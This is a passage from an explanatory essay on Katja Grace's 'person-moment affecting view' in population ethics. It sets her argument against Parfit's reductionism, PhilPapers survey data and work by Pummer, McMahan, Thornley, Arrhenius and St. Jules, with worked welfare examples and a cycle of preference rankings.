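# Katja Grace on person-moment affecting views in population ethics

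## What are person-affecting views, and what did Katja Grace ask about them?

The person-moment affecting view is a position in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. It holds that one world can be better than another only for momentary selves that exist in both. Katja Grace arrived at the view, without endorsing it, in a short blog post called *Person-moment affecting views*. The post combines two ideas that each have many supporters. One is that an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody. The other is that there is no deep fact about which momentary selves, spread over the years, make up a single person.

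### Better for whom?

Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist. Suppose a couple can afford either a treatment that relieves their son Ben's chronic pain or a second child, Cara, who would be happy, but not both. In rough numbers, and leaving the parents aside, Ben's life is worth 60 with the treatment and 50 without it, and Cara's would be worth 60.

Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by their total welfare. The world with the treatment contains 60 units and the world with Cara contains 110, so the couple should have Cara. This is an impersonal view because it makes no difference who has the welfare or whether that person would have existed otherwise. On a person-affecting view, the couple should choose the treatment, because Ben is the only child who exists in both worlds and he is better off with it. Cara exists in only one world, so her welfare doesn't count in the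 comparison, whether it is 60 units or 600.

Grace traces this way of counting to two intuitions:

1. World A can be better than world B only insofar as it is better for someone.
2. World A cannot be better than world B for Alice if Alice exists in A but not in B.

The first rules out improvements that benefit nobody. The second rests on the idea that calling someone better off means comparing two levels of that person's welfare. We can do this for Ben, with and without the treatment. But if Alice never exists, she has no level of welfare, not even zero, so there is no level for her actual welfare to exceed. Together, the two imply that we have no reason, for a happy new person's own sake, to prefer the world that contains them.

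Grace summarizes person-affecting views as the position that we should ignore people who exist in only one of the worlds. This goes a little further than the two intuitions, because ignoring Alice altogether means ignoring any agony she suffers. Under the two intuitions, Alice's existence can't make a world better for her, but it remains open whether a life of unrelieved agony could make a world worse for her. Many people who are unmoved by the prospect of creating happy lives feel strongly that we should not create wretched ones.

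The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view in the 1970s: we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many common moral judgments fit this view. Few of us think that a couple who decide against having children have wronged anyone, or that the happiness of the child they might have had weighs against their decision in the way that a living child's happiness would. Total utilitarianism has trouble accounting for these judgments, since it treats a missing happy life as a loss like any other. It also implies that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

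The main reason people reject person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which is also associated with Parfit. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so a policy that changes who meets whom, and when, will change the entire population within a century or two. If the policy also leaves that later population much poorer, none of its members can complain of being worse off, because none of them would have existed under the other policy. Most people still think the policy was a bad choice. A strict person-affecting view can't explain why, since the policy has no victim, but an impersonal view easily can.

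### The further-fact view

Both sides of this dispute usually assume that we can tell which person is which. Grace begins her question by doubting this.

Suppose we compare Alice with somebody at another time or place, called Alice′. Alice′ might be the physical result of Alice waiting for five seconds, an upload of Alice's brain running on a computer, or the person who walked out of a replicating machine on Mars after Alice walked into one on Earth. According to the further-fact view, even if we knew every physical fact about the two of them, there would still be a meaningful open question about whether they are the same person. The extra fact is easiest to picture as a soul. Alice's soul either went to Mars or did not, and two people could disagree about that while agreeing about everything the machines did.

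Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the source of most modern discussion of the subject, argued that there is no such extra fact. His position, reductionism about persons, is that a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological connections, such as having the same brain or remembering the same childhood, all of which we could describe without mentioning identity. Grace speaks only of physical facts, where Parfit included psychological ones too, but the difference matters little for her purposes.

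Parfit compares a person to a club that meets for some years and then stops. Later, a few of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. We may know everything that happened and still be unable to say whether this is the same club or a new one just like it, because all that remains is to decide how to use the words "same club". On a reductionist view, the replica on Mars may be a case of this kind. The five-second wait is not, in practice, because any sensible definition of a person will count Alice and Alice′ as the same person.

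Grace sides with Parfit. If he is right, she says, what exists is a great many person-moments (people as they are at one moment), related to one another in various ways. We group them into "people" because this is useful. Other groupings are possible, and she thinks there is no real answer to which one is correct.

That last step is stronger than denying a further fact. A philosopher might deny that there are souls or anything like them, and still hold that Alice is a particular living animal. The question of whether the replica on Mars is Alice would then have a definite answer, which is no.

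### What philosophers believe about it

To support her starting point, Grace wrote that 87% of philosophers think the further-fact view is wrong. A reader replied that 37.3% of those philosophers had answered "other". This correction matters, and the full figures weaken her claim further.

They come from a survey run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In late 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 completed the survey (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). The departments were mostly English-speaking, and the selection strongly favoured analytic philosophy. The question on personal identity listed the biological view, the psychological view and the further-fact view without defining them. Roughly, the biological view is that a person lasts as long as a certain living organism does, and the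 psychological view is that a person lasts as long as the right links of memory and character do.

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* reports that 114 of the 931 respondents (12.2%) accepted the further-fact view or leaned toward it. Subtracting that from 100% gives 87.8%, which is apparently where Grace got her number. But the remaining respondents did not all reject the view. On personal identity, 8.5% were undecided, 6.2% said they did not know the issue well enough, and 2.8% found the question too unclear to answer. According to PhilPapers' *The Survey questions*, the "other" category includes people who skipped a question as well as those who rejected every option.

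In total, 50.5% chose one of the two rival views. Adding the 2.6% who rejected all three options and the 4.2% who said there was no fact of the matter brings this to about 57%. If we leave out "other" entirely, four in five of the remaining philosophers were against the further-fact view. So Grace was right that the further-fact view is unpopular, but wrong about how many philosophers have rejected it. The opinions were also not very firm, since two-thirds of those who chose one of the three views only leaned toward it.

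In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a second survey, sent in 2020 to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. They warn against comparing its headline results with those of 2009, because they had surveyed a much wider population, made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and begun excluding people who skipped a question or did not know the issue. To show change over time, they give separate figures for departments like those in the first survey, counted in the old way. The table shows both sets of results, using the single-answer percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for the wider group.

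| Personal identity | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 33.6% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Biological view | 16.9% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Further-fact view | 12.2% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| Other | 37.3% | 36.1% | 31.6% |

Very little changed in eleven years. In the wider group, support for the further-fact view rises to 14.9% if we include people who also endorsed another view, but that is still a small minority.

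I think a different gap between these numbers and Grace's use of them matters more. Her argument depends on there being no further fact, and also on the claim that we group moments into people for convenience. The survey hardly addresses the second claim. The half of respondents who chose the psychological or the biological view appear to have been saying what personal identity really consists in. Only the 4.2% who saw no fact of the matter said anything close to what Grace says.

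Answers to a related question show a similar pattern. The 2009 survey asked whether someone survives or dies when a teletransporter rebuilds them from new matter, which is close to Grace's Mars case. Of those surveyed, 36.2% chose survival, 31.1% chose death, and only 6.0% said that there was no fact of the matter. In 2020, 35.2% of a wider group chose survival and 40.1% chose death. The second survey also asked about brain uploading, and 27.5% chose survival and 54.2% chose death. Perhaps some of these philosophers meant only to report how they would use the word "survive". But a reductionist who thinks that such questions are empty cannot claim that most philosophers agree.

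None of this shows who is right. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat a view's popularity among philosophers as evidence that it is true.

### The post

Grace is a researcher and long-time blogger who co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of artificial intelligence. She published the post on her blog, Meteuphoric, and on the discussion forum LessWrong. The blog Qualia Computing reposted it on 28 April 2018, so she wrote it by then.

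A note at the top of Grace's informal post gives its epistemic status as "sloppy thoughts not informed by the literature". She says she hopes actual population ethicists will correct her, or direct her to someone who has already thought the matter through better. The post cites no work on population ethics, and Parfit is the only philosopher it names.

Grace asks what a person-affecting view would look like for someone who rejects the further-fact view. Person-affecting views rely heavily on the concept of a person, but someone who rejects the further-fact view treats that concept as only a convenience. They could let the value of a world depend on a more or less arbitrary definition of a person, look for a definition that is correct for the purposes of ethics, or let people's moments count by degrees. They could also apply the person-affecting restriction to the moments themselves.

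Grace wrote that none of these options sounded very good to her, but neither did person-affecting views in general, and she wondered whether that made her the wrong audience. She had thought of the last option as almost a reductio, a consequence strange enough to count against any view that implied it, but a close friend had told her that it was the obvious reasonable view.

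## How does the argument get from persons to person-moments?

Grace reaches the person-moment affecting view by asking who benefits when a life goes one way instead of another. She thinks aloud and doesn't offer a formal proof, but we can put her reasoning in six steps:

1. There is no further fact about which person-moments belong to the same person. "Person" names a cluster of moments, and we draw the clusters for convenience.
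2. Anyone who still wants a person-affecting view must pick a clustering, arbitrarily or because it is right for ethics, or else use a sliding scale based on how closely moments are connected.
3. A world can't be better for someone than a world in which they don't exist, because there is nothing to compare.
4. When a life goes differently in two worlds, the person-moments after the split exist in only one world each.
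5. Persons and person-moments don't differ in any way that would let a moment benefit from existing when a person can't.
6. So a world can't be better for a person-moment than a world without that moment. Since a world can be better only by being better for someone, only shared moments (those that exist unchanged in both worlds) can make one world better than another.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3 to 5. The first two steps are meant to rule out an obvious answer, that the whole person exists in both worlds and is the one who benefits.

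Grace admits that our usual way of grouping moments into persons works well in the world as it is. But if people replaced most of their memories and character every ten years, a body that lasted eighty years would contain one person under one definition and eight under another. Happiness in the later decades would belong to someone alive now under the first definition, but under the second it would belong to people who don't exist yet, and might not count on a person-affecting view.

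### Can existing be better for someone?

Grace thinks that whether existence and non-existence can be compared depends on what kind of quantity a person's good is, so she doesn't assume that they can't be.

Suppose Alice paints three pictures in world A and never exists in world B. Most people would say that she painted more pictures in A. This comparison works even if every painting needs a painter, because A contains three paintings by Alice and B contains none. But if she finishes one picture every thirty years in A, we can't say that she paints faster there than in B, because someone who paints no pictures in no years has no rate of painting, not even a rate of zero.

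Defenders of person-affecting views need welfare to be like the rate, and Grace supposes for the sake of argument that they are right. The usual reason for agreeing with them is a short argument by the philosopher John Broome, which Theron Pummer quotes in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*. If living were better for Lucy than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Lucy for it to be worse for. Similar reasoning would show that Alice didn't paint more pictures in A than in B, since B contains no Alice to have painted fewer. If we reject that conclusion about paintings, Broome's argument must rest on something special about the words "worse for", presumably that nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist.

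Pummer himself believes that existing can be better for someone than never existing, a position he calls comparativism. He argues for it from reductionism about persons, which is also Grace's starting point. Suppose being a person requires a certain degree of a property, such as a mental capacity. In one case, a thing just reaches that degree, so Lucy exists, but she dies a second later. In another case, the thing falls just short and perishes after a second without having been a person. In both cases, it would otherwise have lived eighty good years as Lucy.

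If death is bad for people because it deprives them of good life, Lucy suffers an enormous loss in the case where she briefly exists. If existing can't be better for anyone than not existing, she suffers no loss in the case where she never exists. We can make this gap as large as we like by supposing she would have lived longer, say eight hundred years instead of eighty, yet the two cases still differ only slightly in one property. Pummer finds it implausible that so small a difference could matter so much, and concludes that never existing is worse for Lucy too. He doesn't think it helps much to say that the borderline is indeterminate, because we would then have to accept that it can be indeterminate whether a tiny difference has enormous importance.

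Pummer concedes that not everyone shares his intuition. Anyone who accepts Jeff McMahan's view of death can also resist Pummer's argument for comparativism. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan argues that the badness of a death depends on the good life lost and on how strongly the person would have been linked, psychologically and through the brain, to their later self. One second into her existence, Lucy has almost no such links, so her death is hardly a misfortune for her and is much like never having existed. Pummer assumes instead that losing good life is bad for people even when they would have been only weakly connected to their later selves.

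Rejecting step 3 would block Grace's argument but wouldn't save person-affecting views. If existing can be better for a person, then creating a happy child makes the world better for someone. Elliott Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that even total utilitarianism would then satisfy the requirement that a better world be better for somebody.

McMahan holds that causing people to exist can't be better for them but can be good for them, and that such effects also give us moral reasons. We could say the same about a happy person-moment that exists in only one world. This would keep step 3 but reject the idea that one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone.

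### Alice the computer scientist and Alice the pilot

Suppose, though, that existing can't be better for anyone. Grace compares world A, in which Alice is a computer scientist, with world C, in which Alice makes different choices as a teenager and becomes a fighter pilot. Alice is unsuited to flying and finds it unsatisfying.

On an ordinary person-affecting view, A is better for Alice, because she exists in both worlds and her life goes better in A. But the computer scientist at forty is a person-moment that does not exist in C, and the pilot at forty is one that does not exist in A. If people can't benefit from existing, it is hard to see how either of these moments could, and then A doesn't seem to be better for anyone.

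Grace considers three replies:

- A is not better than C on account of Alice's experiences as an adult, and we should accept the person-moment affecting view.
- Things are better or worse only for whole people, over their whole lives, and never for moments.
- Moments can benefit from existing even though people can't.

Grace dislikes the appeal to whole people because it seems to require a correct definition of a person as something larger than a moment and fundamental to ethics. She thinks this is something like the further-fact view. Without some idea of how moments and people differ, she also isn't tempted to say that moments can benefit where people can't. That leaves the person-moment affecting view.

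The argument depends heavily on treating the two forty-year-olds as different moments. By contrast, we count a boy in pain and the same boy cured as one person with two possible levels of welfare. If one moment of Alice's life could likewise have been either happy or unhappy, then A could be better for that moment. But in C, Alice has a different job, lives among different people and is thinking about different things. The two moments have little in common except that both are Alice at forty, and calling both of them Alice relies on the clusters again.

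Thornley describes theories that compare different people across worlds, by pairing a healthy child in one world with a different, sick child who would be born in the other. We could pair moments the same way. But pairing them by person would return us to a view about persons, and ignoring persons when we pair them would leave us close to an impersonal view.

McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* discusses a case much like Alice's. A young philosopher hopes for a job in a prestigious department, where she would have had a better life. The department rejects her, she goes somewhere less good, and for a time she reasonably regrets it. Then she has a child with one of her new colleagues. After that, she may be unable to regret, for her own sake, missing the better life, because that life would have lacked too much of what she cares about.

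McMahan concludes that two things matter, rather than identity, when we compare our lives with others we might have led. They are how much the other life would have contained of what we actually care about, and how similar we would have been in it to how we are now. This gives Grace some support, since it implies that a difference between two possible lives can matter less to someone the further the lives diverge.

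But it only partly supports Grace's conclusion. McMahan distinguishes between a life that is worse for someone because it contains less welfare and one that is worse because it gives them a self-interested reason to wish things had gone otherwise. Alice's life as a pilot contains less welfare however far it has diverged from the alternative. Since she doesn't enjoy flying, she may also have reason to wish she had chosen differently, unless flying has brought her a family she wouldn't give up. She would also have some interests, such as avoiding suffering, in any life. Grace concludes that nobody benefits at all because the moments are different, but on McMahan's account Alice's reason for regret can be stronger or weaker.

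### Do whole lives need a further fact?

Grace's reason for rejecting the appeal to whole people looks like the weakest part of the argument. Reductionists think identity is nothing more than the connections between moments, but they can still hold that those connections mark out a life. The computer scientist and the pilot are each linked to the same teenager by an unbroken chain of memories and intentions. A reductionist can say that this is why both careers are ways for Alice's life to go, without appealing to a soul.

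Bastian Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, defends whole lives as the unit of moral concern while granting Parfit's claims about identity. He writes about trade-offs between people, but his point also applies to the creation of new people. He separates psychological connectedness, the overlap in memories, beliefs and plans between two times in a life, from psychological continuity, which requires only a chain of strong connections from one time to the next. Connectedness fades over the years, but he argues that continuity either holds or doesn't, so an old woman can be fully continuous with a childhood she barely remembers.

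Steuwer argues that continuity is the basis of our concern for ourselves. He imagines learning that we will develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone will torture us after we have lost many of our present memories and plans. He sees no reason why that loss should make the news less horrifying.

Grace says that if benefits belong to whole people, they can't be a function of benefits to moments. This is like how a shop can do better this year than last year even though no single sale took place in both. Its takings come entirely from sales, but we are comparing the shop's results. In the same way, A could be better for Alice because her life there contains happier moments, without being better for any of those moments.

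This position has difficulty with borderline cases. Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* adapts a case of Parfit's in which a man called Emile enters a machine that replaces some of his cells with those of Leah, a person who so far exists only as a digital file. At setting 0 Emile comes out unchanged, and at setting 1000 the person who comes out is exactly like Leah. If there is always a definite answer about whose life it is, then at some setting, replacing a few more cells must end one life and begin another.

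Thornley uses this case to argue against theories that deduct a fixed amount of value for each life, but it is just as awkward for a person-affecting view. Suppose that Emile will die today unless he enters the machine, and that whoever comes out will have forty happy years. On one side of the line, Emile himself gets those years, while on the other they belong to a newcomer and count for nothing. We could avoid this sudden drop by letting the years count for less and less as the setting rises, but that would replace the line with a sliding scale.

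It is also unclear why a restriction on persons should carry over to person-moments. The two can differ in important ways even if there is no deep difference between them. A heap of sand involves no further fact beyond its grains and their arrangement, but it has a slope, which a single grain lacks. Similarly, people make plans, keep promises and look back on what they did, all of which takes time. Thornley mentions that impersonal theories can seem to treat people as mere containers of value, which is part of the appeal of person-affecting views. It is hard to see how that worry about people could support a theory about moments, which last almost no time.

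### Thornley's shorter argument

Grace could answer that nothing important should depend on a grouping we made up for convenience. Thornley turns a similar thought into an argument against person-affecting views, in a footnote to his paper on fission:

1. On person-affecting views, our obligations can depend on whether the people affected exist now, exist in the actual world, or would exist whatever we did.
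2. That can depend on questions of personal identity.
3. Questions of personal identity are empty, which means that we can't discover the answers and can at most stipulate them.
4. Our obligations can't depend on the answer to an empty question.

It follows that person-affecting views are false. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument, though he doesn't rest his case on it.

In his companion paper, Thornley imagines a future scientist who can create a duplicate of Tutankhamun, with the same DNA, memories and desires. Suppose a new person's happiness gives us no reason to create them, but a returning person's happiness does give us a reason to bring them back. Then whether the duplicate's happiness gives us a reason to create him depends on whether doing so would resume Tutankhamun's life or begin a new one. Thornley argues that if there is no fact about which it would be, we can't make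 one outcome better than another by stipulating an answer.

Grace's reasoning and the argument in Thornley's footnote share the premise that there is no fact about who is who in such a case. Thornley doesn't commit himself to this premise, and for the main argument of the companion paper he assumes that such questions do have answers. In the footnote, the premise is a reason to abandon the person-affecting restriction. Grace keeps the restriction but applies it to moments, so that who is who no longer matters. But a similar question may arise about moments. If Alice at noon differs between two worlds only by a faint itch, is that one moment or two? Requiring an exact match would give a definite answer, but two worlds would then share very few moments after they diverged.

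Thornley's argument may also prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) points out that holding people responsible for past actions and having special concern for our own future also seem to depend on personal identity. If morality can't depend on empty questions, the argument threatens blame too. A reductionist might reply that blame should follow the underlying connections of memory and character, whether or not we call the earlier and later person the same. But then a defender of person-affecting views can say the same about welfare, because those connections are real even where the question of identity is empty.

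Grace ends with four options for someone who wants a person-affecting view and no further fact:

1. Moments can benefit without existing in both worlds, as long as they belong to a person who does. This supplies the difference between people and moments that she couldn't find earlier, but it requires a definition of "person", which will be either arbitrary or somehow the right one for ethics.
2. Benefits belong to persons, and are not a function of benefits to their moments. This requires a definition of "person" too.
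3. Moments matter on a sliding scale. A future moment counts for more if even a narrow definition of "person" would unite it with a moment that exists now. The difficulty is to explain why some moments count for less because they are incomparable, when the scale apparently compares them all.
4. Only shared moments can make one world better than another, as the person-moment affecting view holds.

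## What would the view count as good, and would it favour creating people?

A moment that exists in both worlds is the same in each, including how happy it feels. So if welfare is only a matter of experience, the person-moment affecting view never ranks any world above another.

This applies to small choices too. Suppose Alice has a headache and could take an aspirin. If she does, there will be a comfortable Alice in half an hour, and if she doesn't, there will be a different Alice whose head still hurts. Each of these person-moments exists in only one world, so the aspirin benefits neither of them. Grace asks whether making herself happy in three seconds isn't also just bringing about a happy moment instead of a different, sad one. On this view, the happy moment's own benefit is never a reason to bring it about.

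### Meddling preferences

Grace thinks a preference utilitarian can avoid this result. On that view, the good is the satisfaction of preferences, whether or not their holder learns of it. A person at a shared moment can't feel different in two worlds, but her wishes may come true in only one of them. Suppose Alice becomes a computer scientist in world A and a pilot in world C. The teenage Alice who exists before the worlds diverge is a shared moment. If she wants the adult Alice to be a computer scientist, she gets her wish only in A. That makes A better for her, and so better overall if nobody else at a shared moment minds.

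The teenager can't find out at the time that she will get her wish. If she saw some sign of it in A, her state of mind would differ from the teenager's in C, and they would no longer be the same moment. Grace accepts this, but some philosophers might not. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, asks whether people benefit from a satisfied desire only if they know, or at least believe, that it is satisfied. Requiring belief would not be a problem here, since the teenager could confidently expect a career in computing in both worlds and be right only in A. But if she has to be aware of her wish coming true, she never benefits, and all worlds tie again.

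Grace calls a moment's preference about what happens to other moments a "meddling preference", and she says all value seems to come from these. A shared moment's preferences about its own experiences are equally satisfied in both worlds, though it might also want something that isn't about anyone's moments, such as a forest's survival. On this view, joy is never directly good, and is good only if somebody wanted somebody else to feel it. Nor is it directly good for people to get what they want and know they have it.

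Grace says the world would apparently be just as good if a moment had instead wished for a later moment to be tortured, and this had happened. Ordinary preference utilitarians also count cruel wishes, but they weigh the victim's wishes against them. If a sadist wants the torture with strength 5 and the victim wants it to stop with strength 500, they would call the torture clearly bad. On the person-moment affecting view, the victim's moments during the torture exist in only one world, so their wish for it to stop doesn't count. The victim's earlier moments do count, and their wish not to suffer may well outweigh the sadist's. But a victim born after the worlds diverged has no earlier moments to count.

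A numerical example shows how far this is from ordinary views. Suppose Alice's adult life would contain 70 units of welfare if she became a computer scientist and 30 if she became a pilot, and that her teenage wish for one career or the other has a strength of 10.

| | World A: computer scientist | World C: pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Alice's welfare | 70 | 30 |
| Wish satisfied, if the teenager wants computing | 10 | 0 |
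| Wish satisfied, if the teenager wants to fly | 0 | 10 |

On an impersonal view or an ordinary person-affecting view, A is better by 40 units whatever the teenager wants. On the person-moment affecting view, A is better if she wants to be a computer scientist, and C is better if she wants to be a pilot. C would still be better if the pilot's life had 3 units of welfare instead of 30, because adult Alice's welfare doesn't affect the comparison.

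The teenager probably also wants to be happy as an adult, whatever job she does. If that wish is stronger than her wish to fly, A is better after all, but only because of what she wants at sixteen. She may also have changed her mind, having longed to fly for three years and then wanted to write software for one. All of those moments are shared, and it isn't clear why the latest ones should prevail. If we count each year equally, her wish to fly outweighs her wish to write software by three to one.

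It is also doubtful whether wishes like these benefit the person who has them. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett notes that many of the things we want seem to have little to do with our own welfare. He points out that we want things for somebody's sake. A parent, for example, may want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If only wishes for our own sake can benefit us, the teenager gains nothing from wanting a good career for adult Alice's sake. Someone who has replaced persons with person-moments can't give the usual reply, that adult Alice's sake is the teenager's own because they are the same person.

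### Ben and Cara again

A world in which Cara is born and one in which she isn't share none of her moments. So on this view, neither a happy life for her nor a miserable one counts in itself. Either can matter only because of what other people want.

The ordinary person-affecting view favours treating Ben's pain over having Cara because Ben exists either way. That reason fails for moments, because the Ben who is free of pain next year exists only if he has the treatment, just as Cara exists only if his parents have her. The reason to treat him is that Ben wants it now and his parents want it for him. If his wish has a strength of 20, theirs for him 15, and their wish for a second child 10, the treatment wins by 35 to 10. But if Ben were a baby, too young to have wishes about next year, and his parents badly wanted another child, the treatment could lose.

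The verdict on misery is harder to accept. Suppose Cara would have a disease that filled her short life with pain. If nobody at a shared moment minded, creating her would not be bad at all. We might try to fix this by counting miserable moments against a world while still counting happy ones for nothing. In *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2003) doubts that we can defend this asymmetry even for people. He points out that if Broome's argument shows that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it also shows that existing can't be worse.

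Applied to person-moments, this fix would also have consequences well beyond the creation of people. Ben's future will contain some headaches however well the treatment works. If those headaches counted against a world and his future pleasures counted for nothing, then, setting aside what anyone wants, it would be best if he had no future at all.

The philosopher Peter Singer proposed something similar for preferences. On his "debit view", a new unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Creating someone whose preferences will all be satisfied therefore adds nothing, and any preference that will go unsatisfied counts against creating them. Singer used this to argue that we can't make up for killing one person by creating another. But nearly everyone has some preferences that are never satisfied, so nearly every new life would be a loss. McMahan, in *Are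 animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is untenable.

### Would existing people come first?

Grace expects the view to be less strange in practice. Person-moments often care about later moments of the same person, which often gives us a reason to give someone a good future for the sake of their earlier moments, which wanted a long and happy life. People also care to some extent about others who don't exist yet. After thinking about it "very briefly", she guesses that the result would resemble a moderate person-affecting view, which gives existing people limited priority over those yet to be created.

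Suppose the people alive now want each unit of Ben's future welfare with a strength of 1, and each unit of a possible child's welfare with a strength of 0.1. The treatment would give Ben 10 more units, worth 10, while Cara's life would contain 60 units, worth 6, so the couple should choose the treatment. If the strength for a possible child's welfare were 0.2, Cara's life would be worth 12, and they should have her instead.

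These numbers assume that people want good lives for themselves and others, and want better lives more strongly. That is roughly true of many people, but it doesn't have to be. If everyone alive cared only about their own future, new people would have no weight, and if everyone wanted humanity to die out, happy new people would make the world worse. People who hold a moderate view usually believe that existing people really matter more, but on the person-moment affecting view, the weights only describe what the people at shared moments happen to want.

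This dependence on people's wishes has one advantage. Arrhenius objects that if we count everyone's welfare but give extra weight to people who exist in both outcomes, we still face the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a new person's welfare counts a tenth as much as an existing person's, and ten existing people fall from a welfare of 60 to a welfare of 1, losing 590 units in total. Adding 5,901 new people with a welfare of 1 would outweigh that loss. Any fixed weight above zero gives the same result if enough people are added. But people's concern for newcomers probably doesn't grow in proportion to their numbers. We may want a next generation without wanting it twice as much if it is twice as large. If so, the person-moment affecting view needn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion, although it would in a world whose inhabitants wanted enormous populations badly enough.

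### Preferences in place of moments

Michael St. Jules discusses closely related views in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (2024). On a preference-affecting view, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but we should be neutral about creating new preferences that will be satisfied. We get such a view by applying the rules of a person-affecting view to preferences instead of people. For instance, we might count only the preferences that exist now, or only those that will exist whatever we do.

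St. Jules adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of this and want only to read about science, and he would be more satisfied with his life. If only subjective well-being matters, taking the pill is better for him. St. Jules thinks taking it could be worse for him if he would prefer not to, because new desires shouldn't be able to outweigh what he already cares about. The person-moment affecting view has the same implication. The moment when Arneson considers the pill is shared by both worlds, and he wants to keep his marriage then, while the contented reader of science exists in only one world.

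The two approaches differ more over joy. A moment is over almost at once, but a preference can last for years. The same preference could therefore exist in two worlds and be better satisfied in one, with its holder aware of this. In *Some implications of radical empathy* (2025), St. Jules suggests that if Alice is disposed to enjoy skiing, it is better for her to ski more, even if she doesn't expect to enjoy it. Likewise, a teenager who longs to fly might already be disposed to enjoy computing more than flying, which would be a reason to prefer world A despite her dreams.

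That is much closer to what most people believe about happiness. But it requires us to say when preferences in two different worlds are the same preference. Someone who doubts that this question has a real answer for people may also doubt that it has one for preferences.

St. Jules reaches conclusions like Grace's about creating new people. Preference-affecting views are neutral about creating happy people for their own sake, and St. Jules expects them to give less priority to preventing extinction. Extinction might still be bad for people alive at the time. It would be bad on the person-moment affecting view if enough people at shared moments wanted humanity to continue.

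### Which worlds can we compare?

Several readers of Grace's post questioned whether such views let us compare worlds at all. One pointed out that nobody alive now will be alive in 200 years, and asked whether this means that nothing that far off matters. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* gives the example of a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, but would make life much better for the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. Because of the non-identity problem, a strict person-affecting view counts only the small loss to people alive now, and so ranks the policy as worse.

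The person-moment affecting view allows a partial answer, because a world includes its whole history, and two worlds with entirely different future people can still share the present. If people today want their distant descendants to live well more than they mind the small sacrifice, the policy is better. If they don't care, it is worse, however much their descendants would suffer without it. On Grace's view, then, the distant future matters only as much as people at shared moments want it to.

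One reader raised a weaker objection, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, there is a world in which a stray particle damaged some DNA and this reader was never born. The same is true of everyone, so if we ignore people who are missing from some world, nobody has any moral value. This objection works only against a view that ignores everyone who doesn't exist in every possible world. Person-affecting views compare two worlds at a time, so Alice's absence from a third world doesn't stop A from being better for her than C.

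Another reader came close to Grace's conclusion. On this reader's account, Alice doesn't exist in both A and C. Each world contains a successor of the Alice who existed before the worlds diverged, and we can compare the worlds only by asking which world people wanted before that point. Grace's view is slightly broader, since the two worlds can share moments even after they diverge. An old friend overseas might be exactly the same in both worlds until news of Alice's career arrives, and until then the friend's hopes for her would count.

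### Going round in a circle

One reader thought that an argument in Arrhenius's paper was devastating for person-affecting views, even if we know exactly what a person is. The argument involves three worlds, each of which lacks somebody who exists in the other two. Arrhenius uses groups of people, but we can put one person in place of each group:

| | First world | Second world | Third world |
|---|---|---|---|
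| Xan | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| Yusuf | 5 | 10 | does not exist |
| Zoe | does not exist | 5 | 10 |

Only Yusuf exists in both the first and second worlds, and he is better off in the second, so the second is better. The third is better than the second because of Zoe, and the first is better than the third because of Xan. These rankings form a cycle, which contradicts our normal assumption that "better than" is transitive, since transitivity would make the third world better than the first.

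If only experience matters, the person-moment affecting view avoids this cycle, but only because it never ranks any world above another. Cycles return once we count preferences. Suppose Alice could become a computer scientist (world A), a music teacher (world B) or a pilot (world C). M0 is Alice at sixteen, before she has chosen. M1 is Alice at twenty, a computing student who can still switch to teaching. M1 exists in A and B but not in C, where Alice went to flight school. The numbers show how well each world satisfies each moment's preferences, assuming only M0 and M1 matter.

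| | A: computer scientist | B: music teacher | C: pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| M1 | 0 | 5 | does not exist |

M0 is the only moment that C shares with A or B, so A is better than C by 3 to 2, and C is better than B by 2 to 1. But A and B also share M1, and adding the two moments' preferences makes B better than A by 6 to 3. If Alice chooses computing (A) over flight school (C) and later switches to teaching (B), each choice leads to a better world than the alternative. Yet she ends up in B, which is worse than C.

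We could respond by ranking worlds only for each moment separately and refusing to say which is better overall. Arrhenius considers the same reply with persons in place of moments and rejects it, partly because it doesn't help when we have to choose. We could also give up transitivity, but then it would be hard to say what Alice should do at sixteen, since whichever career she picked, another would be better.

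A more promising reply is to let the ranking of two worlds depend on which others are available. With all three careers open, we might count only M0, the one moment that exists in all three worlds. A then comes first, followed by C and B, and the cycle disappears. This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether one option is better than another shouldn't depend on what else is available. But the philosopher Chris Meacham, responding to a similar argument against person-affecting views, says our ordinary moral judgments seem to violate this principle too, so we shouldn't accept it without an argument.

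That may be right, but it doesn't determine what Alice should do at twenty. Flight school is no longer available, and both of her remaining options contain M1, so B is better than A and she should switch to teaching. To avoid B, she would have to keep ignoring M1's preferences because of a career she turned down four years earlier.

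## What else can be held if persons are not fundamental?

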